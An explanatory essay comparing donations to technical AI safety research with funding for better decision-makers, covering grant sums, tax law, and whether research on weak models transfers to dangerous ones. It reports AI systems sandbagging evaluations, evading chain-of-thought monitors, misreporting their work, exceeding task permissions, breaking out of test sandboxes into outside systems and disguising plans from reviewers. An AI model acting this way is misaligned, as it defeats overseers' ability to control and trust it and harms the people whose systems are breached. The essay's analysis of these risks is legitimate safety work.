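# Funding technical AI safety work or funding better decision-makers: how the two uses of money compare

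## The choice facing donors and the money involved

Philanthropic funding for AI safety consists of private donations meant to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes severe harm. It started small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, turned to the dangers of AI in 2005 and relied on a few private donors. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute in 2015. A year later, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, began its own programme. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, count $330 million in grants from that programme by 2023. Most of the field's effort went into technical research until November 2022, but a large part of it moved to policy after ChatGPT was released that month.

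A donor today can pay for research on AI systems, most of it on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, or try to improve who decides how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. The useful comparison is between what the next grant would achieve in each area, rather than between the areas as a whole, because both already exist and no donor can end either. A donor who considers technical research indispensable might still give the next million dollars to a campaign for regulation, because other funders already pay for the best research. Similarly, a donor might fund research despite believing that politics will determine the outcome, because they have found no political group worth funding.

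### The terms

Technical safety work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to show when they do not. For example, a donor might pay a university group to check whether a language model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

The disputed part of technical safety work is safety-adjacent work, which studies or improves systems that could not themselves cause a catastrophe, and whose relevance to later, dangerous systems is in doubt. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a grant to make chatbots "hallucinate" less, or invent fewer facts, to argue that "AI alignment" names several aims which can conflict. One aim is a system that reliably does the task its users set, another is a system whose use does not worsen social ills such as misinformation, and a third is a future system that does not pursue aims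 of its own against human interests. Reducing hallucinations serves the first aim and probably the second. It may set back the third, because a system with hidden aims becomes harder to oversee as it becomes more competent. The argument is conceptual and shows that the aims can conflict, but not how often they do.

Steering funding is money meant to change who the decision-makers are, what they know or what constrains them. A decision-maker is anyone whose choices determine how AI is built, released or regulated, such as a company head, a board member, a legislator or a senior official. In 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards. A less visible example is a fellowship that places engineers in congressional offices.

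Integrity means keeping commitments, telling the truth and acting on stated principles when that requires sacrifice. A donor cannot buy integrity directly but can reduce the sacrifice involved, for instance with a grant that pays the legal fees of employees who report that an AI company broke a safety promise.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff explain it with a hypothetical researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research, her grant may add very little, however good her results, since one of those teams would probably have found them anyway. Their real example is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI development. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere,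 so the grant barely changed the pace of development but gave the funder some say over safety. Neither side can check its estimate, because both depend on what would have happened without the grant.

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar. The first million dollars given to a new testing group may pay for its only engineers, while the tenth million may pay for the work the group ranked last. A group's strong record with past money is therefore weak evidence of how much good a further gift would do.

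### Two positions

The case against funding more technical work starts from competition. If rivalry between companies sets the speed and direction of AI development, and nobody is able or willing to stop or redirect it, then development is uncontrolled and a finding about a harmless system does not change its course. The leading company may ignore the finding, adopt it and move faster, or adopt it while a rival does not. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that AI companies will struggle to "resist the competitive pressures of their industries" without accountability for the whole industry. Campos and Schiff report a harsher version of the argument, in which the companies most concerned with safety are mainly to blame for the acceleration, and their safety research does not make up for it. On this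 view, few people have both the authority and the character to halt development, so money should go towards finding such people, informing them, or binding those already in office.

Defenders of technical work reply that even well-intentioned decision-makers need technical tools. A board that wants to delay a release needs a test that exposes the fault, and a company willing to pay for safety needs a method that works. Whether work on weak systems can produce these tools depends on how AI develops. Campos and Schiff trace one influential view, that capabilities would grow gradually, to the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, who held it from about 2015. If capabilities do grow gradually, each generation of systems resembles the next closely enough for lessons to carry over, and later models may do part of the safety research. Karnofsky, who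 now works at Anthropic, has also made a pragmatic case for measures that reduce risk without slowing a company down. Unlike funding better decision-makers, such measures can lower risk under leaders whom no donor could have chosen or improved.

### The money

The technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) made $40 million of grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. In late November 2025 it had three grant investigators, or one for about every $47 million granted that year. The team had tripled its headcount over the year, and its staff judged that the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If they were right, marginal value had not yet begun to fall at $140 million, and the team lacked people to assess proposals rather than proposals to fund. But the staff were judging their own grants, most of which were too recent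 to have shown results.

Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. This insider's estimate is consistent with the size of Longview Philanthropy, the next largest adviser to donors in the field, which had six AI grantmakers in November 2025.

The money, like the judgement, is concentrated. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated in early 2025 that over half of all philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, on Coefficient Giving's advice. Many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. Few other funders can replace one of that size when it leaves an area. By then, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks and many think tanks outside the United States. Coefficient's policy staff disputed part of this, saying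 they could find other donors for right-of-centre policy groups but lacked promising groups.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could greatly increase the money involved. Donors often cite a total of $37.8 billion, calculated by Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and Forbes estimated that each founder held about 1.8% of it, so each pledge would be worth roughly $5.4 billion.

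That figure is now far too low. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private share price in October. Anthropic listed its shares in November at $83 each. At that price the pledge is worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. A Reuters calculation in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the founders' stakes at nearly $150 billion, so 80% of them would be closer to $120 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 four days later.

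The founders have no legal obligation to pay any of it. Anthropic's filing, quoted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients, and sales restrictions prevent them from selling most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. They have not pledged the money specifically to AI safety, and the US Treasury secretary says at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

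AI safety groups have relied on promised money before. The Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed along with FTX in 2022 and left grantees without money they had counted on. One difference with Anthropic, Jeff Kaufman of the nonprofit SecureBio told Transformer, is that employees earned their stock legitimately, so nobody could claw back gifts already made, even if the shares later became worthless.

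Employees' gifts may arrive sooner than the founders'. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged some $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more at $95 a share. Many of these employees cannot sell or give most of their shares before spring 2027. Some of the stock will also sit in donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend grants over time and have no annual payout requirement.

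The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds an even larger pool. Its OpenAI equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million of grants that year, or one dollar for every four thousand it held (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Giving has since sped up. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

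At least $425 million of the money announced by the OpenAI Foundation is for purposes other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reports that another $250 million went to studying AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The foundation also has a programme for technical solutions to AI's risks, AI Resilience, and Christiano joined its board in September 2026. The foundation's home page gives no budget for the programme.

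How short of grantmakers the field would be depends on the share of this money that goes to AI safety. If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over ten years, distributing it at the pace of Coefficient's technical team would take about 240 investigators, several times the number Hazell thinks exist. If a tenth of the money went to AI safety, that portion would take about 24. Making larger grants to fewer recipients would lower the number further but concentrate the funding more.

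### What US law lets each donor fund

American law limits how far different types of organisation may enter politics, which determines which of these fortunes can pay for which work. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, named after a clause of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange the charity may not support or oppose any candidate for office. It may do only a limited amount of lobbying, which means pressing legislators to pass or reject particular laws. Most charities can opt for a fixed scale that lets them spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual spending and smaller shares above that, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million a year may thus put $250,000 into lobbying. Research, training and general policy analysis normally don't count towards the limit.

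Private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one family or company, face a tighter rule. A foundation that pays for lobbying owes a 20% tax on the amount it spends, but it may give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying.

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of advocacy group that may lobby for its cause without limit and may spend on elections as long as election work is not its main activity. Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no charitable deduction, and the group can usually keep their names private.

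A political action committee, or PAC, exists to influence elections. An ordinary federal PAC may take at most $5,000 a year from one person and may give money to candidates. A "super PAC" may take unlimited sums from people and companies, but it must spend them independently of the candidates it favours. Both kinds disclose their donors.

Nearly every large donor can fund technical safety work, but charitable money can fund only some of the work of getting better decision-makers. It can pay for a fellowship for officials or a think tank, but for only a small part of a campaign for a bill and none of the effort to elect the bill's sponsor. Good Ventures is a private foundation and the OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so neither can give to candidates or PACs. Donor-advised funds are held by charities, so the same ban on election spending applies to them. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund,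 which holds 5% of the company's shares, is legally an ordinary company and could have been free to give politically, but Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political gifts from it, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

That leaves companies spending their own funds and individuals spending money they have not already committed to charity, which is one reason some donors urge others to move their gifts from research to advocacy. Tax rules, however, favour research. If a donor's deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, giving $100 to research costs $65, while giving $100 to lobbying through a 501(c)(4) costs $100. The difference is much larger for a long-serving Anthropic employee, because the company adds three shares to each one pledged through its donation programme.

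## What research on today's systems can do about more dangerous ones

Tax law makes research cheaper for a donor to fund, but the saving is worthwhile only if the research lowers risk. Work on today's systems could help engineers learn how to make later, more powerful systems behave. It could also uncover a fault that leads somebody in charge to delay or restrict a system. Most of the debate has been about whether the engineering lessons carry over. In 2026, though, the effects most visible to outsiders came from test results and accidents that changed a company's plans.

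### Whether lessons carry over

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began as a technical research group but has put more of its effort into policy since 2023. Barnett and Scher (2025) set out its governance team's thinking in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They write that the field is on track to build systems far beyond human ability with "little to no understanding of how these systems function". If such systems arrive soon, they expect that AI will by default escape human control and take power from humanity in pursuit of its own aims. They favor an internationally coordinated halt on frontier development until researchers have good grounds for confidence, which they say could take decades. They do not oppose technical research, since the halt would give it time to mature. But a donor who shares their view will expect little from another year of grants for technical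 research while the companies keep their current speed.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* attacks research into weak systems more directly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The essay concedes that the optimists have experiments and a fairly convincing theory, while the pessimists have almost nothing but theory. But the experiments are on today's models and the theory is about AGI, so on this view, finding that a chatbot is easy to control is no reason to expect the same of AGI.

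Deception is the main reason to expect such a gap. A weak system has nothing to gain from fooling its overseers, so if it behaves well in a test, the training probably worked. A system strong enough to pursue its own aims over months would behave just as well in that test, because developers retrain systems that misbehave and release systems that don't. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes how a system could feign good behaviour until people have released it or made it more capable, then cause a catastrophe once they can no longer prevent it. Good results on systems with no incentive to deceive would then be poor evidence about a system that has one.

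The best reply is that the incentive and the skill to deceive both grow gradually, so clumsy deception should appear well before skilled deception, and some already has. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is one researcher's account of models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. When Anthropic questioned its model Claude Mythos 5 about harm it might have done during a security exercise, the model admitted more if told that no outside observer would see its answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the running notes a model writes as it works. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing.

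Researchers can study all of this now, which seems inconsistent with the claim that there is "nearly no data". But when a model hides its abilities because it was instructed to, that shows only that it can, not whether a later model would choose to.

The essay's claim also depends on a sharp line between AGI and everything short of it. If the purposeful pursuit of goals comes in degrees, each new model is evidence of how much of that pursuit comes with a given level of ability. Someone who believes in the sharp line can answer that any system that is easy to control is therefore not yet AGI. That may be true, but it means that no result obtained before AGI exists could count against the claim.

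Safety methods may also stop working as systems improve. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. If raters can't check a future system's claims, they can only reward the ones that sound true. Dung and Mai make a similar point about AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. People may be no more able to judge a debate between far more intelligent machines than a gorilla is to judge one between humans.

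Gradual growth helps here too, because developers can repeat the same tests on each generation and may see a method weaken before it fails. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's checks flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's training methods seem to have kept working. But OpenAI's comparison of the two models also showed that monitoring chains of thought had become less reliable.

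Repeated testing can still miss problems. In four incidents, Claude models broke into outsiders' real computer systems during security exercises that Anthropic believed had no connection to the internet. The company admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its staff had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution, and they built one only after the incidents showed them what to test for. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic hypothesizes that updated training explains the improvement, which would be the kind of carry-over that defenders of research hope for.

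The sceptics' strongest argument is that people can learn from accidents only if they survive them and stay in control. A system able to take power from its developers may allow no second attempt, so they would have to succeed the first time, using methods tested only on systems that could not take power. Defenders reply that if capabilities grow gradually, many smaller failures will come first, and Anthropic's four incidents fit that expectation. But a system clever enough to plan would hold back while it was likely to lose, so the small failures might stop just as systems became dangerous.

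How much research on today's systems can help with more dangerous ones depends a good deal on whether systems try to deceive people before they can do irreversible harm. If they do, overseers can practise on systems that still deceive badly. The signs of concealment in 2026 are only weak evidence for this more hopeful order, because testers had asked for the most striking of them.

### Why several weak methods may not add up to a strong one

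Companies combine several safety methods so that they don't depend on any single one carrying over to more dangerous systems, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. Dung and Mai show that how much this could help depends on whether the methods fail independently. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, and fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance of a total failure stays at 10%, the same as with one method.

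Reality probably lies in between, and a simple model shows what this implies for funding. Suppose there is a chance q that some condition defeats all n methods at once, and that otherwise each method fails independently with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is q + (1 − q) × pⁿ. With q at 5% and p at 10%, the risk is about 6% with two methods and 5% with ten, so the eight extra methods reduce it by less than one percentage point. Adding a method that fails half the time but is unaffected by the shared condition halves the remaining risk to 2.5%. Dung and Mai likewise conclude that research should often favour methods that fail under different conditions over methods that fail less often.

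To find out how much existing techniques overlap, they took seven proposals for preventing catastrophe and asked how each would fare under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay a safety tax, the extra cost or delay of building a system safely.
- Capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A strong tendency to deceive emerges early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
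- Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave across the board.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model learns the wrong lesson from its safety training and behaves badly in new situations.

Dung and Mai worked by reasoning from the literature and ran no experiments. Their summary comes out as follows.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that defeat it |
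|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's answers | All except the safety tax and collusion |
| Feedback from AI | An AI rates answers against written principles | All except the safety tax |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor's judgements train a stronger system | All except the safety tax |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | All except early deception; the safety tax is unclear |
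| Representation engineering | Engineers alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception, wrong lessons |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | Safety tax, wrong lessons |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Safety tax; extreme capabilities and collusion are unclear |

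The cheapest techniques for developers share nearly all their weaknesses, because they all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from large amounts of text. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of those weaknesses, but they would make a system so much more expensive or less capable that a company in a race is unlikely to adopt them. The most promising affordable combination is debate with representation engineering, since both would fail only if the model learned the wrong lessons from training. However, Dung and Mai know of no leading system that uses debate, and it is unclear whether it works in practice.

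This evidence is thin. Dung and Mai count early deception and collusion against iterated amplification in their discussion but not in their summary table, and they are similarly inconsistent about Scientist AI and extreme capabilities. A yes or no for each condition also can't show how often two methods would fail at the same time. Finally, they left out monitoring and safety testing, so a company's real defences are more varied than their list.

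But they may not be independent. In its most serious incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had concluded, despite good evidence to the contrary, that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that the company later ran on the model's reasoning accepted the same conclusion and raised no alarm. A newer kind of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

The analysis gives donors a reason to fund methods that companies neglect instead of refinements to those they already use. But a safe but expensive method lowers risk only if someone is willing to pay for it. Although Dung and Mai write about technical methods, they call political action central to making that happen. They suggest publicly financed projects, which would be under less pressure to keep up with rivals.

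### Repeating the search on each new model

A procedure for finding safety fixes might work on the next generation of models even if no particular fix does. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduces safety failures in language models, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with little human help. If the agent can repeat its work on each new model, researchers don't need to show that last year's fixes still apply.

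In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this idea on a larger scale. They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and obedience to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. For each failure, they picked an open model that clearly showed it. The models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

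Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results. The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed, so raising a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one of them made the total score zero. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model and never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also tested each result on a benchmark the agents did not know about.

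Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. The original models were very small, though, so even the larger ones were still far from leading systems.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This result is less impressive than it first looks, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's headline comparison for deception also uses the average human proposal, which closed 20% of the gap, against 85% for the agents. The agents' lead over the best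 human proposal was much smaller.

The costs matter more to a donor. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the processors that train the models, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour proposal. If the result holds up, paying people to lower scores on familiar faults would add little. Work on building good tests is scarcer, especially for faults that nobody can yet measure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

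In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The optimists' case depends on weaker systems correcting stronger ones, but here the stronger model led by only two points (158 to 156) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. The 65% was also measured with the type of audit that Sonnet had spent those hours optimising for.

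Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks. The agents also did not work on failures that have no benchmark or that appear only after days of independent work. The check for lost abilities was loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every one of those methods passed the check.

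A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods. Most were simple re-runs in the hope of a lucky score, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. None of this affected the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. If an automated researcher did try, the sceptics' original worry would apply to the system doing the safety work.

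The agents also tended to settle on one standard technique for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers. Repeating this kind of search on every new model would probably produce more cheap methods with overlapping weaknesses.

### How harmless today's systems are

The dispute over whether research on today's systems carries over to more dangerous ones is based on the assumption that today's systems could not themselves cause a catastrophe. That is surely true of the small models in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, but it became doubtful during 2026 for the leading companies' best systems.

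In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Another OpenAI model got into an Australian health database. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The worst of Anthropic's incidents affected 15 outside systems and ended with Mythos 5 inside a security company's database.

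GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Sol but played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra under its own risk policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first for any model, on 1 September. With the right tools and access, a model rated Critical can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards on 3 September.

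None of these break-ins was a catastrophe, and nobody has shown that Astra could cause one. But a criminal group or a hostile state could do great damage with the abilities the rating describes, so it is no longer safe to assume that the leading systems are harmless. Research that makes these systems easier to contain or harder to misuse can therefore reduce a present risk, whether or not it helps with later ones.

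The incidents are much weaker evidence about deception. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The models had been reckless in carrying out their instructions, which is a different problem from a system that hides its aims and waits to act on them.

### From a test result to a decision

Findings about an AI system can lower risk even if they don't apply to any other system, as long as they change what a decision-maker does with that one. OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 includes several examples.

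After the August evaluations, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI said its monitoring and security standards had to stay ahead of the growing risks. The test results were only part of the cause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) tied the slowdown to a model's escape from its test environment.

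On September 20, a research model in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had designed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run ended about two and a half hours later. In response, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found flaws that the company had not known about, which it then fixed.

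During a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. If a company gives reviewers access, donors can fund technical work like this that bears directly on leading systems.

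### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex that October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in the company's tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which nobody has named publicly.

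By cancelling the debut, OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would have valued. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to abandon a task when it became hard. But a model that persists with hard tasks may also exceed the limits of its instructions, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within those limits.

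For the test to matter, OpenAI needed an evaluation that measured honest reporting and respect for limits. The model had to fail it visibly, which a model better at deception might not have done. Then someone with enough standing had to take the result to leaders who were willing to give up a launch. Technical grants can improve the evaluation and perhaps make it harder to fool, but they cannot provide leaders willing to act on the result.

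If OpenAI's leaders had been willing to ignore the evaluation result, GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have gone on sale in October. Users would have received a more persistent model that sometimes exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, from a family that includes OpenAI's first model with a Critical cyber rating. The evaluation would have been just as accurate, but it would not have prevented any of this. Conscientious leaders who lacked the evaluation might also have released the model in good faith.

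The value of a better test therefore depends on how often leaders act on its results. Suppose a test catches a dangerous fault half the time, and a grant raises that to 70%. If leaders act on nine results in ten, the grant raises the share of faults they stop from 45% to 63%. If they act on one in ten, the share rises from 5% to 7%. These numbers are invented, but with any others, good technical work and good decision-makers would still make each other more valuable.

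GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been an easy case. Customers dislike an assistant that misreports its work, so even a leader who cared only about profit had some reason to wait. A fault that users would never notice is a better test of a leader's character. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite such a fault, its greater ability to evade monitors. The company had respectable reasons, since the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it and the model broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's tests cast doubt on the second reason, because GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Careful leaders could disagree about such a release, and careless leaders could easily use the same evidence to justify it.

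Leaders respond differently to similar warnings. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to carry on. By then Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause and had disclosed three of its four break-ins. The two companies' evidence was not identical, so the contrast may reflect more than their leaders' judgement. The findings did at least change Anthropic's public position. It later supported a coordinated slowdown, and one reason it gave was the difficulty of predicting its models' behaviour, which the incidents had exposed.

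A company can also withhold an unwelcome result. The public's information about GPT-6.1 Astra's failures comes from OpenAI, and a leader determined to release the model could have kept it secret. Outside testers make failures harder to hide, but they usually need the company's permission to test an unreleased model. The main bill prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced in Congress in July. It would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to material published by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who supports it. If that is all it requires, a company could comply and still release a model that had failed its own tests.

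## Whether safer methods are spent on faster development

When OpenAI repaired its test environments during its 11-day pause, it made the next training run safer and also removed a reason not to start it. Just as a driver with a seat belt may drive faster, a company with better safeguards may train bigger models, release them sooner or connect them to more of the outside world. The risk offset is the share of a safety gain that is lost to this extra risk-taking. At 100% the whole gain is lost, and above 100% the risk is higher than it would have been without the safer method.

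### Problems that leaders can see

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argued that some successful safety research does more harm than good. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials can understand it, and so are unlikely to release a system while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release a system that still has it.

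Suppose a future system has one legible problem and one illegible problem. Its developers would delay release until the legible one was solved in 2035, and researchers would discover the illegible one in 2034. If a grant brings the legible solution forward to 2033, the system is released a year before anyone knows about the illegible problem. On this reasoning, the grant does the same harm as research that makes AI more capable, because both shorten the time left for finding the illegible problem.

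Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback. Dai thinks that making such a problem legible is worth almost as much as solving it, since leaders will then wait for a solution. It may even be a better use of effort than working on the solution, because companies seldom adopt a solution to something they don't recognise as a problem. He also expects this work to be neglected, as researchers and funders tend to share the leaders' blind spots. The argument implies that a research group can go from useful to harmful without changing what it does. Once it has convinced everyone that its problem is real, further progress towards a solution speeds up release, and the group would do better to move to a problem that leaders don't yet recognise.

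Readers asked Dai for examples, and he later published a list of problems he had tried to make legible. Convincing examples are scarce partly because, by definition, a problem that convinces a sceptical reader is already becoming legible. For the same reason, nobody can say how much of the total risk comes from illegible problems, and the argument depends heavily on that share.

Many critics doubt that legible problems delay releases. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", a highly legible failure. About a week later, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. If companies release their systems regardless, solving a problem makes those systems safer without bringing the release forward. Dai's argument therefore depends on leaders being responsible enough to hold back a system with problems they can see. On this point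 at least, a donor who thinks the companies are reckless has a better case for funding technical work than one who thinks they are careful.

OpenAI's record fits neither account. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults its leaders understood, but it had released GPT-6 Astra knowing the model could evade monitors. Legible problems seem to delay some releases, and Dai's argument applies to those releases.

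According to Dai, Paul Christiano defends work on today's models by arguing that work on legible problems may prepare researchers for less legible ones. Researchers who learn to make current chatbots do what people want may gain skills they need for systems whose work nobody can check. Dai answers that they should still ask whether some even less legible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on.

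Other critics distrust the form of the argument, which opposes something good because people will respond badly to it. Such reasoning could rule out many good things. But the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable system does damage only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. Anyone who accepts that case needs a different reason to reject Dai's. The best one is probably that capabilities research nearly always brings dangerous systems closer, whereas safety research does so only when it solves the problem that was delaying them.

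A harsher version of the argument doesn't depend on how leaders react. Training on human ratings, as in RLHF, removes the faults that raters notice but may reward the ones they miss. Hidden faults could then grow however careful the company is.

Even if Dai is right, his argument covers only part of technical safety work. Fixing a fault removes a reason to delay development, but some grants fund tests, and a test that exposes a new fault is a reason to delay.

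### Work that companies would have paid for anyway

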